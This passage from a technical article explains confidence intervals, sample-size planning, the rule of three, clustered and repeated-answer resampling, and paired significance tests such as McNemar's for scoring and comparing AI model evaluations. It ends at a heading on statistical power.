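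The bootstrap imitates repeated evaluations by drawing n outcomes at random from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed. The interval is the middle 95% of the accuracies from thousands of resamples. Pires and Amado (2008), in *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that right-or-wrong answers require no simulation, because the number of correct answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution with success probability p̂. For 40 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 34 to 45 correct, or 68% to 90%. Like the Wald interval, this method treats the observed accuracy as the true one.

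The table compares the intervals, in percent. The last two columns give the exact coverage with 50 questions.

| Method | 40 of 50 | 20 of 20 | Coverage at a true accuracy of 80% | Coverage at a true accuracy of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 68.9–91.1 | 100–100 | 93.8 | 63.5 |
| Wilson | 67.0–88.8 | 83.9–100 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Agresti–Coull | 66.7–88.9 | 80.6–100 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 66.3–90.0 | 83.2–100 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
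| Beta, uniform prior | 66.9–88.7 | 83.9–99.9 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 67.4–89.2 | 88.3–100 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| Bootstrap | 68.0–90.0 | 100–100 | 93.8 | 63.5 |

For a score of 40 out of 50, the choice of interval method moves either end by less than three percentage points. The choice matters much more when a system is very accurate. A system with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 questions right 36% of the time, and the Wald and bootstrap intervals then shrink to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

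### Perfect scores and the rule of three

A simple rule gives the limit for a perfect score. If a system's error rate is e, it answers n questions without a mistake with probability (1−e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms of (1−e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1−e) = −3.0. For small e, ln(1−e) is about −e, so:

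upper limit for the error rate ≈ 3/n

If a system answers all n questions correctly, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the error rate could still be about 15% (13.9% without the approximation). After 300 out of 300, it could still be 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake. The same rule limits the accuracy of a system that gets everything wrong, so one that fails all of 75 tasks could have a true accuracy of up to 4%.

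The rule puts the whole 5% risk of a miss on one side because accuracy can't go above a perfect score. The Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its limit is about 3.69/n, as Agresti and Coull note, and the table gives 83.2% for 20 of 20 rather than 86.1%. With one mistake, or 19 of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

### Wald coverage jumps around

The Wald interval doesn't get steadily better as the number of questions grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage for many combinations of n and p and found large jumps between neighboring values. Some of their results for the 95% interval are below. Coverage is the same for p and 1−p, so the first column gives accuracies above 50%.

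| True accuracy | Questions | Coverage | Questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 80% | 30 | 94.6% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 99.5% | 591 | 94.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

With 100 questions, coverage is 95.2% at a true accuracy of 89.4% but 91.1% at 89.3%.

In the last row of the table, adding one question lowers coverage by about 15 points because the interval for a system with exactly one mistake no longer contains the true accuracy of 99.5%. If the system gets one of 591 questions wrong, the interval starts at 99.4994%, just low enough to contain that value. If it gets one of 592 wrong, the interval starts at 99.5003%, which is too high. Exactly one mistake occurs in about 15% of evaluations of this size.

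Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when at least five correct and five wrong answers are expected. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can then still be as low as 87.5%, even in very large samples. Requiring ten of each raises that minimum only to 92.6%. Higher confidence levels don't help either. With 20 questions, the 99% Wald interval has an average coverage of only 88.3%.

"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) concludes that nobody should use the Wald interval. It recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 questions. For more than 40, these two and the Agresti–Coull interval are similar, and the paper recommends Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest. It calls the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully conservative unless coverage must be at least 95%. The Wilson interval has better coverage than the Wald interval, with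 almost the same average width.

### Is the approximation good enough for AI evaluations?

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for language model evaluations, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The CLT approximation assumes many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many of today's benchmarks are small because expert questions are expensive, and rejects the approximation for fewer than a few hundred questions.

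One simulation study checked how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. It drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%, then generated 200 data sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while the Wilson interval and the Beta interval with a uniform prior contained it close to 95% of the time, even with very few questions.

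Agresti and Coull calculated the exact coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over evenly spread true accuracies. The Wald interval's average coverage was 92.2% with 100 questions, 87.5% with 30 and 64.1% with 5. The Wilson interval's average stayed between 95.1% and 95.5%.

However, the averages depend heavily on assuming that all accuracies are equally likely. With 100 questions, more than half of the Wald interval's shortfall comes from true accuracies below 3% or above 97%, which make up 6% of the range. Between those limits, its average coverage is just under 94%. The assumption also favors the Bayesian interval, which used the same uniform prior that generated the data, so its average coverage is 95% by construction.

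Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. They report much the same behavior as before. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small n, but this faded quickly as n grew. For the three fixed accuracies, one can also calculate the coverage exactly. Each cell gives the Wald interval's coverage in percent, followed by the Wilson interval's:

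| Questions | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 / 97.9 | 88.6 / 96.7 | 40.0 / 91.4 |
| 30 | 95.7 / 95.7 | 94.6 / 96.4 | 78.2 / 93.9 |
| 100 | 94.3 / 94.3 | 93.3 / 94.1 | 87.7 / 96.6 |

So the criticism holds without the uniform distribution, but how much it matters depends on the accuracy. With 100 questions and an accuracy between 50% and 80%, the Wald interval misses the true accuracy slightly more often than it should, and the difference would change few decisions. At 95% accuracy, it misses more than twice as often as it should.

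The expected number of wrong answers (or correct answers, if those are rarer) is therefore a better guide than the number of questions. A threshold of a few hundred questions is stricter than necessary for mid-range scores and too lax for a system that is right 99.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately do not give an exact cutoff.

HumanEval is a programming benchmark with 164 problems. For 137 correct solutions, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. For 160 correct solutions, the Wald interval is 95.2% to 99.9% and the Wilson interval is 93.9% to 99.0%, so switching from Wald to Wilson raises the highest plausible error rate from 4.8% to 6.1%.

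For a plain right-or-wrong score, there is little reason to accept even a small error, because common statistics software computes the Wilson interval in one line. But Miller's approach uses the same kind of formula for clusters, repeated answers and fractional scores, which the Wilson formula can't handle without changes.

### Clustered questions

Clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, so they need a fair number of clusters, not just many questions.

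Bowyer and colleagues also simulated this case. In their model, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)) distribution, where θ is the system's true accuracy. A small d makes the clusters very different, and the correlation between two questions in the same cluster is 1/(d+1). They drew θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and d from a Gamma(1,1) distribution. With at most 100 questions, intervals from clustered standard errors still missed θ too often, as did all the methods that ignored the clusters.

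Only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had the right coverage at every size. To compute it, one draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by the probability, given that pair, of the observed number of correct answers in every cluster. One then resamples the pairs in proportion to these weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ as the ends of the interval.

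The simulated clusters had an average correlation of about 0.6, while Miller's measurements on real tests imply correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, so the clustered standard error should do better on many real tests than it did here. The Bayesian method also had the advantage of assuming the kind of clusters that generated the data. It kept its coverage under a different distribution of the true accuracy, but real clusters may not follow a Beta distribution.

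Survey statisticians often use a simpler method and put the effective number of questions into the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson formula. The 500 questions in the earlier reading test are equivalent to about 192 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the Wilson interval is 73.8% to 85.0% with n = 192, compared with 76.3% to 83.3% with n = 500. This method needs a reasonable estimate of the correlation, which a handful of passages can't provide.

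### What to resample when each question has several answers

If a system answers every question K times, the standard error comes from the variance of the questions' average scores, and the 95% interval again extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. In the earlier pilot with 100 questions and five answers each, the averages had a variance of 0.107. That gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of 73.6% to 86.4%.

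The bootstrap can do the same job, but only if one resamples the right thing. In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed compared several schemes on a simulated classifier with 70% accuracy. Each test had 200 inputs, and they repeated it 2,000 times. With five answers per input, the results were:

| What goes into each resample | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width (points) |
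|---|---|---|
| Random questions, each with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Random questions, then five random answers from each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Random questions, with one random answer from each | 100% | 12.7 |
| Random questions, with only the most common answer | 0% | 8.9 |

Resampling whole questions with all their answers is the right choice, because each question's average already contains the answer noise. Also resampling the answers within each question counts most of that noise twice, which makes the interval too wide. The Python package *evalstats* uses this two-level scheme by default when there are at least three runs.

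How much too wide the two-level interval is depends on how much answer noise there is. Almost all the noise in Indeed's simulation was answer noise, and the interval was 31% too wide. In the pilot above, where questions cause most of the variance, it would be only about 5% too wide.

Using one random answer per question gives the spread of a single run, which is much wider than the spread of a score averaged over five runs. Using the most common answer measures a different system. If each answer is correct with probability 0.7, the majority of three is correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. That is the right accuracy to measure only if the product also takes a majority vote.

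Indeed also tried the normal approximation on the question averages. Its intervals had 94.7% coverage and almost the same width as those from the best bootstrap. This supports Miller's view that the bootstrap is unnecessary for plain accuracy with a few hundred questions. The engineers still prefer the bootstrap because it works unchanged for other statistics, such as agreement scores, that would need new formulas.

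This assumes that the questions are a sample from a wider population. For a claim about a fixed benchmark, you keep every question and resample only the answers to each one. The resulting spread is √((K−1)/K) times what it should be, where K is the number of answers per question, so with five answers it needs to be multiplied by 1.12. With one answer per question, the method doesn't work because every resample is identical.

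According to a label Arawjo quotes, the error bars on some recent Anthropic results come from "bootstrap sampling within problems". If the sampling kept all the problems fixed, as the label suggests, those bars leave out question noise. When clustered questions represent a wider population, the bootstrap resamples whole clusters, with all their questions and answers.

### Which interval to use

The Wilson interval is the best default when there are few questions and each has one right-or-wrong answer, and you can keep using it as the number of questions grows. The Beta interval with a uniform prior is equally good if you want a probability statement about the accuracy. Both intervals are wide when the test is small. For 8 correct answers out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. A common remedy for small samples is to replace 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution,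 but this barely helps the Wald interval. Agresti and Coull found that with 15 questions it raised average coverage only from 81.9% to 83.7%.

The Wilson interval is less reliable when the true accuracy is very close to 0 or 100%. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of about 99.8%, its coverage drops to 83.8%, because it contains the true accuracy only when the system answers every question correctly. A single mistake gives an interval that ends just below the true accuracy. The coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval never falls below 92% with more than ten questions, and that of the Clopper–Pearson interval never falls below 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore the safest choice for a claim such as "at least 99% reliable", where being wrong has serious consequences. If the system made no mistakes, the rule of three gives the limit directly.

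When questions are clustered, clustered standard errors are adequate if there are many clusters and the score isn't extreme. If there are many clusters but the score is near 100%, the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson formula with the effective number of questions is better. With only a few clusters, the Bayesian model is the most reliable of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tested, but its result depends on the assumed form of the clusters. Adding passages helps more than refining the formula.

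The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta formulas use counts of right and wrong answers, so they don't work for fractional scores, such as partial credit for an answer. For fractional scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used √(p̂(1−p̂)/n) even for fractional scores, which makes intervals too wide. For 50 scores with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that formula gives 5.7 points, but the correct standard error is 2.8 points.

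For small sets of fractional scores, *evalstats* uses a smoothed bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score so that the resamples aren't limited to the observed values. Its documentation reports that this did better than three other kinds of bootstrap in simulations of small evaluations. It can't account for kinds of failure that are missing from the sample, though. If a system usually scores 0.9 but occasionally scores 0, a test with 20 questions may contain no zeros, and any resampling method will then give an interval that is too high and too narrow.

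## Choose the number of questions for a wanted precision

Someone planning an evaluation usually knows how precise the score has to be and needs the number of questions that will achieve it. The margin e is the distance from the score to either end of its 95% interval. In the simple interval, it equals z√(p(1−p)/n), with z = 1.96. Solving for n gives:

n = z² × p(1−p) / e²

For an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 after rounding up. Other combinations give:

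| Expected accuracy | Margin of 10 points | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 95% | 19* | 73* | 203 | 1,825 |

The approximation is poor in the cells with an asterisk because so few questions produce hardly any wrong answers. At a true accuracy of 95%, the simple interval contains the true accuracy only 62% of the time with 19 questions and 88% with 73. With 203 questions it does so 94% of the time, which is good enough for planning.

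The Wilson interval gives better numbers for those two cells. Because its lower end depends on the standard error there, one uses p−e in place of p to put that end exactly e below the expected score:

n = z² × (p−e)(1−p+e) / e²

For an expected accuracy of 95%, this gives 49 questions for a margin of 10 points and 139 for 5 points. A score of 95% on 139 questions has a Wilson interval of 90.0% to 97.6%. The lower end is farther from the score than the upper end, and it usually matters more for a very accurate system.

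### Settle the inputs first

The formula requires an accuracy that hasn't been measured yet. The cautious choice is 50%, which gives the largest n. A small pilot can justify using fewer questions, but its accuracy estimate is also uncertain. If a pilot gives 40 correct answers out of 50, the Wilson interval has a lower limit of 67%, and planning for 67% instead of 80% raises the number of questions for a 5-point margin from 246 to 340.

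Small errors in the guessed accuracy have a larger effect on the number of questions needed when accuracy is high. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) calculated how many cells they needed to test a system that identifies cell types from light spectra. For an interval 10 points wide, they needed 141 cells at an accuracy of 90% and 153 at 89%.

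People use "a precision of 1 point" to mean three different things, so it helps to check which one is intended. At an accuracy of 50%, a standard error of 1 point takes 2,500 questions, a margin of 1 point takes 9,604, and an interval 1 point wide from end to end takes 38,415.

Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the multiplier in the margin of error from 1.96 to 2.58, so keeping the same margin needs 1.73 times as many questions. Halving the margin at the same confidence level needs four times as many.

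If the target is a fixed benchmark of N questions and the evaluator will score only a random part of it, fewer are enough. With n₀ for the number from the first formula, the correction for a limited pool gives:

n = n₀ × N / (n₀ + N − 1)

For a benchmark of 500 questions, this lowers the 246 to 166, provided that the system's results don't vary between runs.

Developers who collect one data set for both training and testing often reserve a fixed share for testing, such as 20%, but this share doesn't directly determine precision. Konstantin (2011), in a blog post, calls such splits arbitrary and recommends choosing the number of test examples with a simpler rule. The margin at 50% accuracy is about 1/√n, because 1.96 × 0.5 is almost 1, so a 1-point margin takes about 10,000 examples whether the whole data set has 50,000 or 5 million. A fixed share can also be too large. Shmyrev (2010), in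 *Intelligent Testing In ASR*, calculated that a test set made from a tenth of a collection of speech recordings was about four times as large as necessary, and it took a very long time to run.

### What Hoeffding's guarantee costs

The formulas above rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of questions without one. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average misses its true value by e or more is at most 2exp(−2ne²). Setting this to δ, the chance of a miss that one is willing to accept, and solving for n gives:

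n = ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

With δ = 0.05 and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 738 questions, nearly twice the 385 for an accuracy of 50% and three times the 246 for 80%. The formula doesn't include the accuracy, so knowing that a system is good doesn't reduce the number of questions.

Hoeffding's guarantee holds for any number of questions, any accuracy and any pattern of partial credit, as long as the questions are independent. If answers are scored simply as right or wrong, evaluators can get the same guarantee with far fewer questions. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) show in *What Are the Odds?* that the Clopper–Pearson interval and a slightly widened Wilson interval also guarantee their coverage, and that both need fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality. These intervals are widest when half the answers are correct, so evaluators can plan for that case and have a computer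 find the smallest n that gives the wanted margin. For a 5-point margin, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 400 questions, so the guarantee adds only about 15 to the 385. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 340 more, but it also covers partial credit and has a formula that fits on one line.

*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, understates how many more examples Hoeffding's inequality requires than the normal approximation. For a margin of 1 point, it compares about 15,000 examples from Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 from the normal approximation, but the 15,000 covers errors in only one direction, while the 10,000 covers both. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 examples to cover both directions.

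Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when errors are very rare. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calculates how many answers a system must give, none of them ridiculous, to show that its true rate of ridiculous answers is below 0.052%. Hoeffding's inequality requires millions. The Chernoff bound, which accounts for how rare the errors are, requires fewer than 10,000, and the rule of three gives about 5,800.

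### Low error rates need relative precision

A margin of 1 point is precise for a system that fails on 20% of questions but nearly useless for one that fails on 1%, because the interval from 0 to 2% covers both a near-perfect system and one that fails twice as often as measured. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) gives 659 as the size of a medical test set for a margin of 1 point at 99% confidence. That number is right only if the error rate is about 1%, in which case the margin is as large as the error rate. At an error rate of 50%, the same margin would take about 16,600 cases.

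For rare errors, it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the error rate. Let q be the error rate and r the fraction, so that e = rq. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

n = z² × q(1−q) / (r²q²) = z² × (1−q) / (r²q)

For small q, 1−q is almost 1, so n is about (z/r)²/q. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a system with a tenth of the error rate needs ten times as many questions for the same relative precision.

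In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) calculated how many characters are needed to test systems that read handwriting. At an expected error rate of about 1%, they call for at least 10,000 statistically independent characters. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then no worse than 1.25 E, where E is the error rate of the best system on the test set, and a difference of 0.3 E between two systems is significant.

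If the best system misreads 100 of 10,000 characters, its true error rate is at most 1.25%. This guarantee is conservative. For a single system with a true error rate of 1%, the normal approximation gives a requirement of only about 6,700 characters, and with 10,000 the limit of 1.25 E holds about 98% of the time. The margin is useful because E is the error rate of the best of several systems, and the best score is usually partly luck.

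Independence matters more. Guyon and colleagues suggest taking 100 characters from each of 100 writers, but each writer's characters form a cluster. A correlation of just 0.01 within clusters would give a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, so the 10,000 characters would give only as much precision as about 5,000 independent ones.

Guyon (2003), in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, turned the result into a rule of thumb, n = 100/q, which makes the test large enough to produce about 100 errors. The number of errors then has a standard deviation of about 10, so the error rate has a 95% margin of about 20% of its value. For a cancer detection task where a simple method failed on 15% of cases, the rule gave 667 cases, and Guyon set aside 700 for testing. The best systems later also had error rates of about 15%, which confirmed the estimate.

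Fixed and relative margins pull in opposite directions as systems improve:

| Error rate | Questions for a margin of 1 point | Questions for 100 expected errors | Margin with 100 expected errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,147 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 2,000 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 381* | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 39* | 100,000 | 0.02 |

The asterisks again mark poor approximations. A system with an error rate of 0.1% will nearly always get all 39 questions right, but by the rule of three, a perfect score on 39 questions is also consistent with an error rate of almost 8%.

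The 1/q rule doesn't depend on the normal approximation. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of requirements for machine learning data, uses a bound that holds for any number of independent test cases. With 95% confidence and q̂ for the observed error rate, it is:

true error rate ≤ q̂ + √(6.0 × q̂/n) + 6.0/n

The relative uncertainty, found by dividing by q̂, depends only on nq̂, the number of errors observed. With 100 errors, the limit is 30% above the observed rate, whether the test had 1,000 questions or a million.

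### Enlarge the number for clusters and subgroups

All the numbers so far are for independent questions. If the questions come in clusters, the number needed is n times the design effect. In the earlier reading test, with five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect was 2.6, so a 5-point margin at 80% accuracy takes 640 questions instead of 246.

The number of passages is often the more useful figure, because finding a good passage can take longer than writing another question about it. With m questions per passage and a correlation of r within passages, the required number is:

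passages = n₀ × (1 + (m−1)r) / m

| Questions per passage | Passages | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 128 | 640 |
| 10 | 114 | 1,140 |

Going from five questions per passage to ten reduces the number of passages needed by 14 but adds 500 questions in total. At least 99 passages (n₀ × r, rounded up) are needed however many questions each one has. Beleites and colleagues point out that laboratories often have thousands of spectra from only 5 to 25 independent patients or cell cultures per class, and the relevant sample size is the number of patients or cultures.

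A test needs more questions in total if its subgroups need their own scores, because the margin of a subgroup's score depends only on the number of questions in that subgroup. In Konstantin's example, a test set has 400 positive cases, so a model's accuracy on those cases has a margin of about 5 points, regardless of the number of negative cases. An evaluator who wants a 5-point margin in each of five school subjects, at an expected accuracy of 80%, needs 246 questions per subject, or 1,230 in total. The overall score then has a margin of 2.2 points.

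Drawing questions at random is inefficient if a subgroup is small. Getting 246 questions from a subject that makes up 10% of the pool takes about 2,460 random draws. Drawing 246 from each subgroup separately takes fewer questions, and the overall score is then the average of the subgroup scores, weighted by their real shares. This score is somewhat less precise than one from the same number of random questions. If one subgroup makes up 90% of the pool and another 10%, and the system is 80% accurate on both, 246 questions from each give the overall score a margin of 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 from 492 random questions.

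With many subgroups, some intervals will probably miss the true accuracy. Ten separate 95% intervals have about a 40% chance of at least one miss if the subgroups are independent. Allowing each interval only a 0.5% chance of missing keeps the total risk at 5% or less, but z rises to 2.81 and the number of questions per subgroup roughly doubles, from 246 to 505. The extra questions make sense if one bad subgroup would block a product launch, but not if the breakdown is only for orientation.

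### Divide the budget between new questions and repeated answers

When a system's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator can improve the score by adding questions or by having the system answer each one several times. Which is better depends on the prices. Let a question cost c, including writing and checking it, and let an answer cost a, including the marking. With n questions and K answers to each, the total cost is:

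B = n(c + Ka)

Write V for the question variance Var(x) and A for the answer variance E[s²]. The variance of the score is (V + A/K)/n. Replacing n with B/(c + Ka) gives:

variance = (V + A/K)(c + Ka) / B = (Vc + Aa + VaK + Ac/K) / B

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so VaK = Ac/K. Solving for K gives:

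K = √( (A/V) × (c/a) )

The budget doesn't affect the best K, only the number of questions. If success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, A is 1/6 and V is 1/12, a ratio of 2. For a question that costs 50 times as much as an answer, the best K is √(2 × 50) = 10. With questions at $50, answers at $1 and a budget of $6,000, the options are:

| Answers per question | Questions | Standard error (points) |
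|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 115 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 109 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 85 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 60 | 3.8 |

Reaching a precision of 3.2 points with a single answer per question would take 250 questions and $12,750. Any K from 5 to 20 answers per question gives almost the same precision, so rough guesses for the prices and variances are good enough. With the earlier pilot's answer variance of 0.066 and question variance of 0.094, K would be 6 at these prices.

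The result changes if the questions already exist. An unused question from a published benchmark costs almost nothing beyond its answer, so each question should be answered only once (K = 1). For a fixed number of answers nK, the answer noise A/(nK) stays the same however the answers are divided among questions, while the question noise V/n shrinks with every new question. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the same trade-off for random subsets of a fixed benchmark. It also identifies a part of the noise in language model judgments that repeats do reduce at a fixed budget, so repeats can still be worthwhile for such judgments.

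Messing applied this reasoning to MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan used all the available questions, 30 in a pilot and then another 170, before adding more prompt wordings. If an evaluator only adds questions, the error stops falling when the questions run out. Asking each question three times from the start wastes money before that point.

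A similar square-root rule applies when a language model marks most of the answers and people mark a few to correct it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives the rule for cheap automatic scores and expensive human-quality labels. At the optimum, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the budget. In the paper's experiment, the best share of answers to label would have been about 17%. The study labeled 5%, which was much cheaper, and still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy. Under the rule, the best number of labels also rises when many systems share them. Sharing labels only works if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on every system, and Fiedler's biology example showed that it may not.

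### Are 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 questions enough?

Evaluators often pick a round number. These are the margins that the usual ones deliver with independent questions and one answer each:

| Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) | Margin at 80% accuracy (points) | Wilson interval for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 74–97% |
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 83–94% |
| 300 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 86–93% |
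| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 88–92% |

The figure of 30 comes from statistics courses, which often teach it as the sample size at which averages start to look normally distributed, not as a rule about precision. A test with 30 questions can show that a system is broken, but if the score is 80%, the Wilson interval runs from 63% to 90%.

One hundred questions seem to be the bare minimum for separating good systems from mediocre ones. Beleites and colleagues recommend at least 75 to 100 test cases for a good but imperfect classifier, but in their own example, 90 correct answers out of 100 were compatible with anything from a quite bad classifier to a good one. They concluded that this interval was too wide for a practical judgment.

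Three hundred questions give a margin of about 5 points, which is enough for many decisions about a single product but too few for a system that rarely fails. At an error rate of 1%, they produce three errors on average, and the true rate could easily be double or half the observed one.

A thousand questions are a reasonable default for a benchmark that reports a single overall score, which then has a margin of 2.5 to 3 points. That margin is still larger than the improvements of a point or less that thousands of papers treat as important every year, according to *Generalization in Classification*. If the benchmark also reports scores for ten subjects with 100 questions each, those scores have margins of 8 to 10 points. Miller also suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, but bases the number on a calculation for comparing two models, not on the margin of one score.

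## Choose the number of questions for comparing systems

Most evaluations are used to compare systems, either to check whether a new version beats the old one or to choose among several models. For a comparison, the relevant error is the sampling error of the difference between two scores, which depends heavily on whether both systems answered the same questions.

### Overlapping intervals are a poor test

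Suppose system A answers 150 of 200 questions correctly (75%) and system B answers 140 (70%). Their 95% Wilson intervals are 68.6% to 80.5% for A and 63.3% to 75.9% for B. Many readers would see the overlap and conclude that the difference isn't significant, meaning that two equally accurate systems would show a gap at least this large more than 5% of the time.

*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out. People often take overlap to mean there is no significant difference, and *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this among false readings of intervals.

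If two scores have the same standard error, their simple 95% intervals separate only when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is only √2 times that of one score, so a gap of 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6%, and the evaluator misses many real differences. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to a proper 5% test.

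Even 84% intervals are right only for independent scores. If A and B answered the same questions, their separate intervals don't contain enough information to judge the difference between their scores.

### Use the same questions for both systems

Wang uses an exam analogy to explain why it helps to compare models on the same questions. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both models take the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the gap. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

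A paired comparison uses the difference on each question as the data. With right-or-wrong scoring, this difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. Let u be the number of questions that only A gets right and v the number that only B gets right. The average difference is D = (u−v)/n. The squared difference is 1 on the u+v questions where the systems disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is (u+v)/n. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives:

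paired standard error = √( ((u+v)/n − D²) / n )

For any kind of score, one can also get it from the two single standard errors and the correlation r between the systems' scores on individual questions:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

With r = 0, this is the formula for independent scores. Miller recommends reporting the paired standard error and the correlation alongside every comparison, because readers can't calculate them from two separate scores. If the questions come in clusters, the clustered formula applies to the differences just as it does to single scores.

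### Three tests of the same result

Suppose the 200 answers in the example split like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 132 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 42 |

The unpaired test uses a standard error of √((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30)/200), or 4.5 points. Dividing the 5-point difference by this standard error gives z, which is about 1.1, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. The paired standard error is √((26/200 − 0.05²)/200), or 2.5 points, so z is about 2.0. An unpaired comparison would need about 620 questions per system to be as precise.

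McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 26 questions where the systems disagree. If A and B are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 26 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.076, which is not significant at the 5% level. The normal approximation gives z = (u−v)/√(u+v) = 10/√26 = 1.96, with a p-value just under 0.050.

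The two versions give different results because the number of disagreements won by A must be a whole number. With 26 disagreements, the exact p-value is 0.076 for a split of 18 to 8 and 0.029 for a split of 19 to 7, and no p-value falls between them. The exact test therefore gives a false alarm only 2.9% of the time. The normal version replaces the steps with a smooth curve and counts only about half the probability of the observed split. This makes 18 to 8 just significant and raises the false-alarm rate to 7.6%.

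The number of disagreements varies between evaluations, so these errors partly average out. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The rate never exceeded 5.4% for the normal version or 3.7% for the exact version, but the exact version missed more real differences. They advise against the exact version and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split on each side from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For an 18 to 8 split, it gives a p-value of 0.052.

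A result this close to the threshold shouldn't decide anything by itself. The 95% interval for the difference, from 0.1 to 9.9 points, is more useful because it shows that A could be barely better or much better. The evaluator should also choose the test before seeing the data. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided exact test because it only checks whether a modified model has become worse. A one-sided test would halve the p-value here to 0.038, but it is only valid if the evaluator picked the direction in advance.

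### Power and the minimum detectable difference

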